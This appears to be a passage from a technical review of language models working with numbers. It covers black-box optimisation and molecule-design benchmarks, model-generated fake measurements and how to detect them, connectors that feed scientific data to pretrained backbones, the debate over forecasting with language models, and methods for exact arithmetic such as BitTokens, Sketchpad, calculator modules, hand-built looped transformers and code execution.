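| Function (inputs) | Opus 5, plain, one at a time | Opus 5, disguised, one at a time | Bayesian optimisation, disguised, one at a time | Opus 5, disguised, four at a time | Bayesian optimisation, disguised, four at a time |
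|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin (2) | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | 0.0012 | < 0.00001 | 0.026 |
| Hartmann-3 (3) | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |
| Hartmann-6 (6) | < 0.00001 | 0.024 | 0.075 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Ackley (5) | 0 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Rastrigin (5) | 0 | 8.4 | 20.3 | 11.7 | 19.9 |

Opus 5 was almost perfect on the plain functions. When the functions were disguised, it no longer found the exact optimum on the three with five or six inputs. Bayesian optimisation scored about the same on both versions, so the disguise had not simply made the functions harder. Opus 5 still beat Bayesian optimisation on all five disguised functions when it proposed one input at a time. When it proposed four at a time, it did better on only two, although the difference on Ackley is well within the margin of error.

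In their reasoning text, models sometimes named the function they were exploring. Regret then tended to fall by several orders of magnitude on the plain versions, and more slowly on the disguised ones. The disguise is an imperfect control for recall, because a model that guessed the function could still use what it remembered about the shape, such as Branin's three optima or Ackley's single deep funnel. The disguised scores may therefore overstate how well Opus 5 would do on a response surface from a real laboratory.

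The advantage was new in Opus 5, too. Proposing one input at a time, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each beat Bayesian optimisation on only one of the five disguised functions. The advantage also depended on written reasoning. In a second arrangement, the model saw all the earlier inputs and values at each turn but not its own earlier thoughts. Opus 5 then lost to Bayesian optimisation on every disguised function, and its regret of 16.0 on Ackley was not much better than the 18.6 of random guessing. Both arrangements gave the model the same kind of numerical record, so its advantage evidently depended largely on the account of the function's shape that it developed in its thoughts.

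### Molecules in place of numbers

The same models then worked on 23 molecule design tasks, with each molecule written as text (ethanol is `CCO`). A program scores each molecule, for example by its similarity to a known drug or by a mixture of desirable properties. The models started with 10 molecules and proposed 20 batches of 10, for a total of 210 evaluations. The benchmark normally allows 10,000.

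Opus 5's ten best molecules scored 0.596 on average across the 23 tasks, on a scale where 1 is usually the maximum. With the same budget, GenMol, a model trained on a large collection of drug-like molecules, scored 0.590, and ExLLM, which adds a purpose-built search procedure to a language model, scored 0.738. GenMol was quicker, and led on 13 tasks by a measure that rewards early progress. Hu and colleagues also compared Opus 5 with six other specialised methods on four selected tasks. Even the most efficient of these needed at least three times as many evaluations to match Opus 5, many needed 20 to 40 times as many, and some never matched it.

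Opus 5 had no special training or search procedure, so this is a stronger result than the one on numerical functions. The scores on individual tasks suggest that it used knowledge of chemistry, although the text format alone could explain the result. Its ten best molecules reached the maximum score on the task that rewards similarity to albuterol, a common asthma drug. It did very badly on two tasks that reward molecules for matching the atom counts in a particular formula, such as C₇H₈N₂O₂. On the measure that rewards early progress, it scored 0.16 and 0.10 on these tasks, while LICO, a specialised method with a budget of 1,000 evaluations, scored 0.94 and 0.82.

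However, the model could do well on several of the tasks by recalling known drugs. These tasks reward rebuilding an existing drug, such as celecoxib, and Hu and colleagues did not disguise the molecules as they had disguised the functions. Recall may not matter to a chemist who only wants a better molecule, but it matters for predicting how the model would do on a class of compounds that the literature barely covers.

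Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov found a similar division when they repeated experiments on LLAMBO, a method that uses a language model inside Bayesian optimisation to tune machine learning programs. Llama 3.1 70B was a weaker predictor than a Gaussian process when it had only the numbers from one task. Describing the problem in words made its early choices much better.

### Inventing the measurements

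All these tasks supply some true values. A scientist short of data may be tempted to ask a model for the values themselves, which leaves it nothing to infer from. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, compared such model-generated data with measurements from a real short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked a language model for a script to generate the readings, first giving it only basic details of the circuit and then the full experimental procedure, including the sensor and diode types.

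The resistance values were the clearest sign that the data was generated. The recorded resistance in the real experiment differed from voltage divided by current by about 0.006 ohms on average, because separate measurements never agree perfectly. In the generated data the difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, no more than a computer's rounding error, so the script must have calculated one column from the others.

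A more detailed prompt did not fix the data. The readings all stayed below 0.3 volts, so they missed the diodes' nonlinear range, which the experiment was meant to examine. They also had a kurtosis of 65.4. Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, or 0 in a common variant. When Kimuya and colleagues asked the model to write the numbers directly instead of a script, the kurtosis exceeded 200.

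Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data beyond their training distribution, however good the prompt, but one circuit cannot establish that. Their main experiment tests the model's skill at writing a simulation more than its skill with numbers. A human programmer could also calculate resistance from the other two columns and forget the noise, and the study had no human-written simulation for comparison. Their check is still useful whoever wrote the script, because if three supposedly independent columns agree to sixteen decimal places, at least one of them did not come from an instrument.

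## Feeding data to a language model as vectors

The chemist's prompts all contained digits. Connectors instead turn measurements directly into vectors for the language model. Heneka and colleagues tried them on simulated radio maps of the early universe.

### Connectors on both sides of the backbone

The maps show the faint radio signal from hydrogen gas at the time when the first stars and galaxies were forming. Each map has two dimensions on the sky and one in time. The researchers simulated about 5,000 of them, each with its own values for six physical parameters, such as the density of matter and the X-ray brightness of young galaxies.

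The backbone is that of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 24 layers and activations of 896 components. In the simplest case, the input connector turns one measurement *x* into a vector by

vector = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *w* and *b* each have 896 components, which training sets. For example, the chemist's reading of 85.5 grams is 1.56 standard deviations above the mean of the five readings. If vectors had only two components, with *w* = (0.2, −0.5) and *b* = (0.1, 0.3), the reading would become (0.41, −0.48). A reading of 85.6 would become almost the same vector, so the method preserves closeness between numbers from the start. A language model's lookup table for tokens does not. Some researchers build similar number-to-vector maps into models that they train from scratch, but here the connector has to suit a backbone that already exists.

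Heneka and colleagues kept the connectors small because a large connector could learn the whole task itself, and the backbone would then only pass the answer along.

They either froze the backbone, so that only the connectors learned, or fine-tuned it. A cheap way to fine-tune is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix *W* in place and adds a correction:

*W*′ = *W* + α · *B* · *A*

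Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose shared dimension is the rank. An 896 × 896 matrix has 802,816 weights, but its rank-2 correction has only 3,584. *B* usually starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered language model.

The training targets are numbers instead of tokens. For the task of estimating the six parameters, the system outputs an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. With a single parameter, whose true value is *p*, the penalty would be

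loss = (*p* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

Suppose the estimate is off by 0.1. The loss is −1.80 if σ is 0.1, 45.4 if σ is 0.01, and about 0 if σ is 1. The loss is lowest when σ, the system's uncertainty, equals the error. Unlike the pretraining loss, it grows with the numerical distance between the estimate and the true value. The full version also covers correlations between the errors in different parameters.

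### Six parameters from one curve

For this task, the researchers averaged each map over the sky to get a curve of brightness over time, then shortened the curve to 47 values. Each value took up one position in the sequence. An extra vector at the end could gather information from all 47, and the output connector computed the six estimates from the activation at that position. Training used 3,800 maps and adjusted about 26,900 weights, while the backbone's 360 million stayed fixed.

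Heneka and colleagues compared this system with the same one built around random weights, and with two dedicated networks of a similar design that they trained from scratch. From best to worst, the results were:

1. the large dedicated network, with 990,000 weights
2. the pretrained backbone
3. the random backbone
4. the small dedicated network, with 32,000 weights

The language model did only slightly better than a copy of itself with a random backbone. It also beat a network with about as many trainable weights, but lost to a larger dedicated network that was still less than 1/300 the size of the language model's backbone. For many parameter values, its estimates nearly matched the larger network's, but the larger network estimated the density of matter more precisely.

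Surprisingly, untrained random weights beat the small dedicated network, and adding more random layers improved the results further. The researchers suggest that a deep random network mixes its input into many different combinations, and the output connector can pick out useful ones. Beating a small dedicated network is therefore poor evidence that training on language helps, so the comparison that matters is with random weights.

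The pretrained backbone also did better when the researchers wrapped the 47 vectors in the markers that normally separate a user's turn from a chatbot's reply. The markers contain no information about the maps, and they hardly helped the random backbone. They probably help the pretrained backbone by providing a familiar context for the unfamiliar vectors.

### The next patch of sky

The other task was to continue a map. The researchers cut each slice of 140 × 140 points into 100 square patches, and the system predicted each patch from the ones before it, given the six parameters and the time. A whole map would take 235,000 patches, so they used 12 consecutive slices (1,200 patches) at a time.

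Many different patches could plausibly come next, so the system had to produce a sample from a distribution. The output connector steers an image network with 490,000 weights, which turns random noise into a patch in small steps. During training, the researchers mix noise *x*₀ with the true patch *x*₁ in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

*x*_τ = (1 − τ) · *x*₀ + τ · *x*₁

The image network learns by flow matching. It predicts *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the patch, and the penalty is the squared error of that prediction.

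The mean squared errors of the predicted patches (lower is better) were:

| Weights trained | Pretrained backbone | Random backbone | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million (everything) | 0.0839 | 0.0871 | same as random backbone |
| 5.5 million (rank 8) | 0.0875 | 0.098 | 0.0951 |
| 2.2 million (rank 2) | 0.0930 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 1.0 million (frozen backbone) | 0.099 | 0.219 | 0.116 |

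The pretrained backbone had the lowest error in every row. When frozen, it had less than half the error of the frozen random backbone, but that comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the frozen random backbone also had nearly twice the error of a dedicated network with the same number of trained weights. The pretrained backbone's error was 8 to 15% lower than that of the dedicated networks. The 15% gap, with a frozen backbone, is the least certain because the runs varied so much (0.099 ± 0.009 against 0.116 ± 0.005).

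The advantage of pretraining shrinks as more weights are trained. When all 360 million were trained, pretraining lowered the error by only 4%. Comparing different rows also makes the dedicated networks look better. The one with 5.5 million weights did about as well as the frozen language model, and a network with 360 million weights trained from scratch matched the pretrained backbone at rank 8.

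At rank 8, the system also has to run about 65 times as many weights as the dedicated network to get an error 8% lower. The researchers did not tune the dedicated networks extensively, so further tuning might narrow the gap in error.

### The dispute over forecasting

Forecasters were reusing language models in this way before physicists tried it. They cut a series, such as hourly electricity use, into short patches, convert each patch into a vector, and feed the vectors to a language model with a forecasting layer attached. Another method is to write the series as digits in the prompt. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), frontier models prompted this way beat specialised forecasting models.

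Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three such systems in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* Time-LLM uses a frozen LLaMA model from Meta, while OneFitsAll and CALF use GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They made three simpler versions of each system by removing the language model, replacing it with a single attention layer, or replacing it with a single transformer layer. On 13 datasets with two error measures each, at least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

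The counts understate how well the language models did, because each had to outperform three other methods at once to come first. Four equally good methods would each come first in about 6.5 of 26 comparisons, and OneFitsAll came first in 7, so its language model seems to have neither helped nor hurt much. Chance cannot explain Time-LLM's poor record, and its training time is hard to justify. It took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, while the simpler versions took about two.

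The researchers also tested CALF with random weights in place of pretrained ones. The version fine-tuned from random weights had the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons. Of the versions with pretrained weights, the fine-tuned one had the lowest error in 3 comparisons and the one without fine-tuning in 5. Tan and colleagues conclude that pretraining on language is unnecessary for forecasting, and the even split supports that for these datasets.

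They then shuffled the input series, which should increase error more in a model that relies on the order of events. On readings from an electricity transformer, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the simpler versions' error by 50 to 56%. On weekly flu cases, however, the error rose by 99% with the language model and by 73 to 77% without it, which weakens their conclusion that language models are no more sensitive to order.

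Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, reply that tests on one small dataset at a time cannot show the benefits of pretraining. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together, then tested them on ten of those and on seven others not used in training. The full collection has more than 8 billion observations. With a frozen backbone, pretrained weights gave a lower mean squared error than random ones on all 17 tests. But the random version was a weak baseline, since it usually did worse than having no backbone at all. Compared with the version without a backbone, the pretrained one did better on six of the ten training datasets and six of the seven held-out ones.

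| Dataset | Pretrained | Random | No backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates (familiar) | 0.332 | 0.426 | 0.385 |
| Road traffic (familiar) | 0.401 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Wind (new) | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| NASDAQ (new) | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |

The 2024 test had included the four familiar datasets on which the pretrained backbone did worse, among them road traffic and electricity, which explains part of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining helped most when the typical level of a series drifted over time, and least when it was stable. A larger backbone did not reliably improve results.

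The system also received a written description of each dataset, which a backbone with random weights could not interpret. Leaving out the descriptions made the forecasts worse, especially on new data. Some of the gain over random weights may therefore come from the descriptions rather than from better processing of the series.

*Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (Riachi, Rasul and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of T5, an older Google language model, on time series alone. Starting from language weights gave lower errors than starting from random ones for all three ways of turning values into vectors, and the gap remained at the end of training. But a version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions, which makes it better at language tasks, did worse than random weights for the first 6 million training tokens. Greater skill with language evidently doesn't always make a model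 more useful for forecasting.

A team with some of the same members later found that the gap can narrow. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast. Starting from random weights took 6.8 times as many training steps to reach a given error as starting from weights pretrained on language, but the random version eventually became competitive. Similarly, pretraining helped most with the sky maps when there was little further training.

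Other evidence is also divided. In *Context-Alignment* (2025), replacing more and more of GPT-2's weights with random ones steadily raised the forecasting error of one system, until that system was no more accurate than OneFitsAll. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It warns that a test that removes the language model but also changes the preprocessing or the tuning budget compares two different systems.

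Even training on the right kind of data does not guarantee a large gain over random weights. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compared seven models pretrained on time series with untrained copies at classifying time series. After a correction for multiple tests, only one pretrained model had a statistically significant advantage over its untrained copy.

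### Simulating physical systems

Whether a language model's weights are useful can depend on the direction in which the model reads. García-de-Herreros, Slusallek and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Partial Differential Equations*, adapted language models to four simulations, including ones of fluid flow and of chemicals that spread and react. The models had to predict a system's final state from its initial state.

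Their four models had similar sizes but two designs. In RoBERTa and BERT, every position can attend to every other, while in GPT-2 and Pythia, as in today's chatbots, positions can attend only to earlier ones. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, at least one of RoBERTa and BERT beat its own random copy on each of the four tasks, but neither GPT-2 nor Pythia did on any of them. When they trained only the connectors and a few normalisation weights, pretraining helped both designs on most tasks, but the errors were much larger overall than with full fine-tuning.

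Larger models did not solve the problem. On fluid flow, the best GPT-2 was 12 times the size of the smallest, but its error was only 5% lower.

The researchers blame the one-way attention, because a point in a fluid depends on its neighbours on both sides. They tested two remedies. One runs the model on the data forwards and backwards, then joins the half of each output that was computed from more of the data. The other feeds the whole sequence in twice and uses only the output for the second copy, when the model has already processed every point. Both improved every task and largely closed the gap between the designs. One-way attention probably hindered Heneka and colleagues less, because their systems either read their answer from the end of the sequence or predicted the next patch.

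Results were more favourable for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) found that a forecaster built on GPT-2 generally beat versions that used a randomly initialised transformer instead. Replacing GPT-2 with the much larger Qwen2.5-3B or Llama 3.2 3B brought no consistent improvement. The results for physical simulation are therefore mixed, but none of these studies found that a better language model reliably makes a better simulator.

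### Borrowed weights without any language

If pretrained weights help because they contain some general structure, text may not be the best source of it. Wu, Mikuni and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training*, compared two other sources, neither of which involved a language model. They used networks that physicists had pretrained on about a billion simulated particle jets, and some of these networks had further training on simulations of the universe. They also pretrained the same network design to estimate the size of up to 6,000 artificial shapes, such as cubes and fuzzy balls.

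The task was to estimate the original mass of a dwarf galaxy from the trail of stars it left behind when the Milky Way's gravity pulled it apart. R² on 2,000 unseen trails was:

| Training examples | From scratch | Particle jets | Jets, then universe simulations | Fuzzy balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.536 | 0.845 | 0.895 | 0.751 |
| 60 | 0.767 | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.898 |
| 180 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
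| 600 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.963 |

Pretraining helped greatly with 24 examples but did not help with 180. The choice of artificial shape also mattered, since pretraining on balls with a sharp edge gave an R² of 0.241 with 24 examples, well below training from scratch. On a second task, estimating properties of the whole universe from simulations, pretraining on artificial data with a log-normal distribution worked best, and some networks pretrained on particle jets were among the worst.

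The network's design mattered more than its pretraining once data were plentiful. With 600 examples, a network with a simpler design and a similar number of weights reached only 0.576.

Given these results, a pretrained language model should be compared with more than a random copy of itself. A backbone that beats its random copy has useful structure in its weights, but pretraining on a few thousand artificial shapes may provide similar structure with much less computation. Heneka and colleagues did not include such a control, and their comparison used 3,800 training maps, far more than the number at which pretrained weights stopped helping here. The two sets of tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a scientist with a moderate amount of data should probably try a dedicated network first.

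### The same number as text and as a vector

When connectors turn measurements into vectors, the language model never receives digits. If it performs better with pretrained weights than with random ones, that shows some of the sequence processing it learned from text transfers to measurements, but it is little evidence of whether the model can do arithmetic.

*One Generator, Any Process* (Bahl, Plehn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the Heidelberg group, shows the separation. The researchers trained systems to simulate particle collisions that produce a Z boson, a heavy particle whose mass is fixed in nature but can take any value in a simulation. They trained on 22 masses, from 80 to 90 and from 100 to 110 GeV (the usual unit) in steps of 1, then tested the systems on masses in the gap, such as 95.

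One version received the mass as text and another through a connector. Both used Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same backbone as for the sky maps, and both worked well on masses from the training set. In the gap, the connector version produced a peak close to the right mass, but the text version did not, and its predicted masses zigzagged as the true mass rose. Bahl and colleagues suspect that the text version relied mainly on the last digit, which Qwen encodes as a separate token. If so, it would have treated 95 much like 85 and 105. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-2B, did better with text but still missed the peak.

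The connector's predictions gradually worsened below 80 and above 110 GeV. Still, the same language model succeeded in interpolating between numbers when it received them as vectors, which it had failed to do when it read them as digits.

Language models may learn from text how sequences develop, and be able to apply this to numerical data. Roger and colleagues ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through Qwen3-0.6B and fitted one linear formula that turned the activations at each token into a single value, so that each passage became a curve. They compared the curves with 10,000 real time series. The closest matches included 686 different series, against 54 when the model had random weights. They take this as evidence that a model trained on text, which contains repetitions and trends, learns patterns that also occur in measurements.

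The matches were loose, though. On new passages, the average squared difference between a curve and its nearest series was 0.72, after scaling both to a variance of 1. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64, even though each nearest series was picked from thousands. The experiment shows that the two kinds of sequence resemble each other, but it only suggests why pretraining speeds up learning.

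Bahl and colleagues found text more useful for describing the kind of collision. They trained on 1,352 kinds and held out 139 others, then tested whether a classifier could tell simulated collisions from the reference data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could only guess, and 1 means it was always right. When the system received the particles' names as text, the median score on the held-out kinds was 0.61, and adding a written list of the connections between the particles lowered it to 0.59. With an arbitrary label for each kind instead, the score was above 0.8 even on the kinds used in training. A much smaller transformer that was trained from scratch and received the connections as a graph scored about 0.65.

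The comparison does not include a copy of the language model with random weights, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from pretraining on text. It does suggest that a scientist who wants to combine a written protocol with measurements could reasonably give the model the protocol as text and the measurements through a connector.

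## Exact arithmetic inside the network or in a separate program

Bahl and colleagues' connector helped a language model interpolate between masses, but it did not teach the model to add. A scientist who wants the mean of 1,000 readings needs every addition to be right. The arithmetic logic unit (ALU) in the computer that runs the model could do these additions in well under a millisecond, but the model has no direct access to it. The hardware multiplies activations by the model's weights and adds the products, and the scientist's numbers exist only as patterns in those activations. A model with 8 billion weights can still write the wrong digit, even though it performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token.

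Some researchers want to close this gap inside the network by changing how numbers enter it, training it to follow a written procedure, building in a calculator, or setting its weights by hand. Alternatively, the model can write a program for the computer to run.

### A better vector for each number

xVal, a method from 2023, changes only the input. It gives every number the same token and multiplies that token's vector *u* by the number's value:

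vector = *x* · *u*

xVal is almost the same as the input connector that Heneka and colleagues used for sky maps, except that researchers build xVal into a model they train from scratch. xVal stores the number in the length of the vector, but the model's layers rescale activations to a standard length. Kreitner and colleagues point out that xVal therefore has to squeeze its inputs into the range from −5 to 5, and a single scale of that size cannot represent both very large and very small numbers precisely.

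They compared xVal with four alternatives by training small models (117 million weights, with a design based on GPT-2) on generated calculations and web text. The numbers ran from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in size, with up to 15 significant digits. The percentages of exactly right answers were:

| How a number enters the model | Tokens per addition, with answer | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
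| Groups of up to three digits | 31 | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| One token per digit | 49 | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| xVal | 8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| FoNE | 8 | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| BitTokens | 8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

The test was hard for xVal because its inputs covered 29 powers of ten. Kreitner and colleagues had to put them on a logarithmic scale, where 85.5 and 85.6 are less than 0.0002 apart. Readings from one instrument rarely span such a range, so the result is weak evidence of how well xVal handles ordinary measurements.

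FoNE represents a number as points on circles, much like the Fourier features that language models learn by themselves. Adding two numbers then only requires adding angles. But Kreitner and colleagues prove that to multiply, a network must in effect recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back into angles. This may partly explain why models that add on circles are worse at multiplying.

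BitTokens is Kreitner and colleagues' own method. It copies the 64-bit format in which processors store most decimal numbers, with 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the fraction. The chemist's reading of 85.5 equals 1.3359375 × 2⁶, so its bits are

`0 10000000101 0101011000…0`

The middle group of bits stores 6 + 1,023 = 1,029 in binary, and the last group stores 0.3359375. Each bit becomes one component of the number's vector, with the value −1 or 1. The vector also contains the bits of the reciprocal, 1/85.5, so that the network can divide by multiplying. The model then predicts the bits of the result.

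Kreitner and colleagues also trained models on one task at a time and scored them by roughly how many of 15 digits they got right before the first mistake. Without the reciprocal, the division score fell from 14.9 digits to 5.3. A more worrying result for data analysis is that BitTokens scored only 8.0 on the mean of two to five numbers, while models that wrote the answer in ordinary tokens scored about 14.5. A model that writes digit by digit runs its layers once for every token and can spread the work over those runs, whereas a model using BitTokens must add, divide and round in a single run.

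An existing chatbot can't simply switch to BitTokens, because its weights were trained on digits. Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only in small models and left large ones to later work. The method also needed a careful training schedule that went from easy to hard problems. Without that schedule, the multiplication score fell from 14.9 digits to 5.8.

### Writing out an algorithm on a sheet

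A person who can't multiply 74,829 by 6,153 in their head can still do it on paper, and written reasoning helps a model in a similar way. But when Balter and colleagues trained models to follow a textbook method in their reasoning, the models got worse. Sketchpad, which Mohsenvand compared with ten language models, succeeds with a stricter version of the idea. It uses the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B, which solved few of the test problems by itself.

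A conventional program lays the problem out on a grid of cells and shows the model three cells at a time, as an image. The model replies with a digit, a carry and the next operation. The program writes these down and moves on, and the model sees nothing of the earlier steps except what is in the three cells. The sum 147 + 255, where a model that answers directly may lose the carry, takes three steps, after which a blank column ends the calculation:

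| Column | The model sees | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7, 5, no carry | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4, 5, carry 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1, 2, carry 1 | 4 | none |

The carry is always on the sheet before the model uses it. The set of possible views is also small. Addition has 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 views, because each of the two digits can be blank or 0 to 9 and a carry is either present or absent. Multiplication, subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446. Mohsenvand trained a small set of additional weights on all of them, which took about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Without these weights, the model got 12 of the views right.

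In this design, each step depends only on its view, so a model that gets every view right is guaranteed to get every calculation right, whatever its length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean and then tested all 2,446 views on a laptop in 3.5 minutes. In ordinary written reasoning, each step can depend on everything before it. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests is enough in that case, because for any such set there is a model that passes it and fails on a longer problem. No test score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol will calculate correctly at every length, although the proof uses a model built for the purpose and does not show that real models fail in this way.

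Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in that comparison and all 200 in a separate test of sums, divisions, square roots and greatest common divisors. The guarantee covers the model's steps but not the program that moves the view, which must also be correct. It also applies only to the hardware and number format tested. When Mohsenvand stored the weights of earlier versions in a 4-bit format, some steps that had been safely correct became wrong.

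The added weights can damage the model's other abilities. An early version of Sketchpad followed instructions correctly 16.4 percentage points less often than the original model. Sketchpad therefore has a switch that restores the original model exactly by multiplying the added weights by zero.

### A calculator controlled by activations

*IGC* describes a module that adds a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B and leaves all the original weights unchanged. The module sits after the model's first layer and works in four stages:

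1. When the user's question ends, an attention step reads the digits of both numbers, and the operation, from the activations so far.
2. The module turns the digits into ordinary integers.
3. The graphics processor adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the integers, and the module selects the requested result.
4. A second trained part feeds the result's digits into the activations of the tokens that follow, from which the other layers write the answer.

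The calculator "inside" the network is therefore the processor's own arithmetic hardware. The new part is the translation between activations and integers. The module has 17 million weights and needed only 10,000 training examples. Each example was labeled with the correct numbers and operation, because ordinary training cannot work backwards through the calculator. Such training relies on small changes in the weights causing small changes in the result, but digits change only in whole steps.

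The BigBench Arithmetic test uses numbers of up to five digits. *IGC* reports these percentages of right answers:

| Operation | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95 | 99 |
| Subtraction | 88 | 99 |
| Multiplication | 22 | 99 |
| Division | 75 | 98 |

The gain in multiplication is large, but 99% accuracy is poor for a calculator, because errors add up. The chemist's mean, with four additions and a division, would be right only about 95% of the time. The processor doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so any error must arise in the translation. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall in division to test questions that differed from the training data. The module also handles numbers only up to a length fixed in advance (10 digits in this version), and it ran only once per reply.

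*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) also leaves the language model, Llama 3, unchanged, but divides the work differently. A small trained part uses the model's activations to choose the operation, while a conventional program copies the numbers from the text, so the network never has to reconstruct digits from activations. Another small trained part decides, token by token, whether to use the language model's output or the calculator's.

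Dugan and colleagues' system got 100% of single operations right, including basic arithmetic, sines, logarithms, exponentials and square roots. According to a description of the work by the physics and AI institute IAIFI, GPT-4o got roughly half right without tools and came close to the new system with a code interpreter. The code interpreter used more than 50 times as many tokens as the new system. But single operations are the easiest case, and a calculator becomes more like a programming language as it can combine more of them.

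### Weights set by hand

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues worked out weights by hand that make a transformer behave like a simple computer, instead of training it to calculate. The input contains both the program and its data, and the network runs over it repeatedly.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended this from one instruction to 22. Loom has eight layers and 4.7 million parameters. It keeps everything in the state tensor, a table of numbers with 155 rows and 1,024 columns, of which 32 are working space, 64 hold data and 928 hold instructions. In each pass through the eight layers, the network fetches one instruction, reads its inputs, calculates, writes the result back into the table and determines the next instruction. It stops when the counter that marks the current instruction reaches zero. The weights are the same for every program,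 so a user can write a program in a subset of C, compile it and load it into the table.

All 22 instructions use the same subtraction step. A machine can add a number by subtracting its negative. Turkcan proved that this step is correct for whole numbers of any fixed length and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The demonstrations include a Sudoku solver, which takes 284 instructions, and the game Snake.

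The default is 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. The chemist's readings round to 21, 32, 46, 64 and 86, which sum to 249. A program that added them exactly in single 8-bit cells would get −7, because the total exceeds 127 and wraps around. Longer integers need a larger table, and by Turkcan's formula 32-bit integers would take 347 rows instead of 155.

Percepta, which the investment firm General Catalyst launched in 2025, put a different kind of computer into a transformer. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced in March that this computer can run C programs for millions of steps. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, explains that the network has seven layers and activations of only 36 components, and that it executes WebAssembly, a simple language to which C compiles. Unlike Loom, which overwrites a table, the network records every step as tokens and looks back through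 them for the current values it needs.

Looking back gets slower as the record grows, because attention normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Tzamos avoids this by giving each attention head queries and keys with only two components. To store something under the number *j*, the network uses the key (2*j*, −*j*²). To look up the number *i*, it uses the query (*i*, 1). The score is then

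2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²

which is highest when *j* equals *i*. For *i* = 3, the keys for 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. Because the keys are points in a plane, the program can find the best one by searching along the outer edge of the set of points. With a million entries, that takes on the order of 20 comparisons instead of a million.

The system writes more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, and it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. If the compiled program is correct, the network's answer is correct too. *The Internalization of Computation*, a commentary on the post, stresses that Percepta compiled the interpreter into the weights rather than training the model to be good at arithmetic. The post is less clear on this because it also describes the model as having learned the interpreter.

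Neither Loom nor Percepta's system is a language model, and neither can be inserted into an existing one. The fast lookup needs attention heads much smaller than those of ordinary models. Tzamos suggests pairing the fast network with a slower, more general one, and Turkcan suggests building rules of this kind into a model for perception.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Use with an already trained language model | Accuracy | Tested on |
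|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | Not shown; the models were trained from scratch | About 98% on single sums, products and quotients | Generated calculations |
| Sketchpad | Yes, with a small set of added weights | 100%, with a proof for any length | Generated arithmetic and algebra, school word problems |
| *IGC* | Yes, with the original weights frozen | 98 to 99% | Short arithmetic questions |
| OccamLLM | Yes, with the original weights frozen | 100% on single operations | Arithmetic and sets of maths problems |
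| Loom | No | Exact by construction, for 8-bit integers by default | Sorting, Sudoku and games |
| Percepta's system | No | Exact by construction | Compiled programs, including a Sudoku solver |

None of these tests used measurements from an experiment.

### Letting the model write a program

With tool use, the chemist's model would write something like this:

```
readings = [20.9, 31.6, 45.8, 63.9, 85.5]
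print(sum(readings) / len(readings))
```

The calculation is then right to about 15 digits, and longer lists cost nothing extra if the script reads them from a file. This already works with any model that can write code. What remains is everything around the calculation, and a theorem of Mohsenvand's gives a useful way to divide it up. When a system passes numbers to a calculator and combines the results, a wrong answer requires at least one of three faults:

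P(wrong answer) ≤ P(calculator wrong) + P(inputs wrong) + P(results combined wrongly)

Doing the calculations in Python almost eliminates arithmetic errors, but many errors in data analysis have other causes, such as a miscopied reading or a badly chosen formula.

Mohsenvand trained a version of Sketchpad that holds a conversation and chooses when to send a calculation to the sheet. It sent the right calculation for 98.3% of expressions embedded in prose, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. Its accuracy fell as the input required more interpretation.

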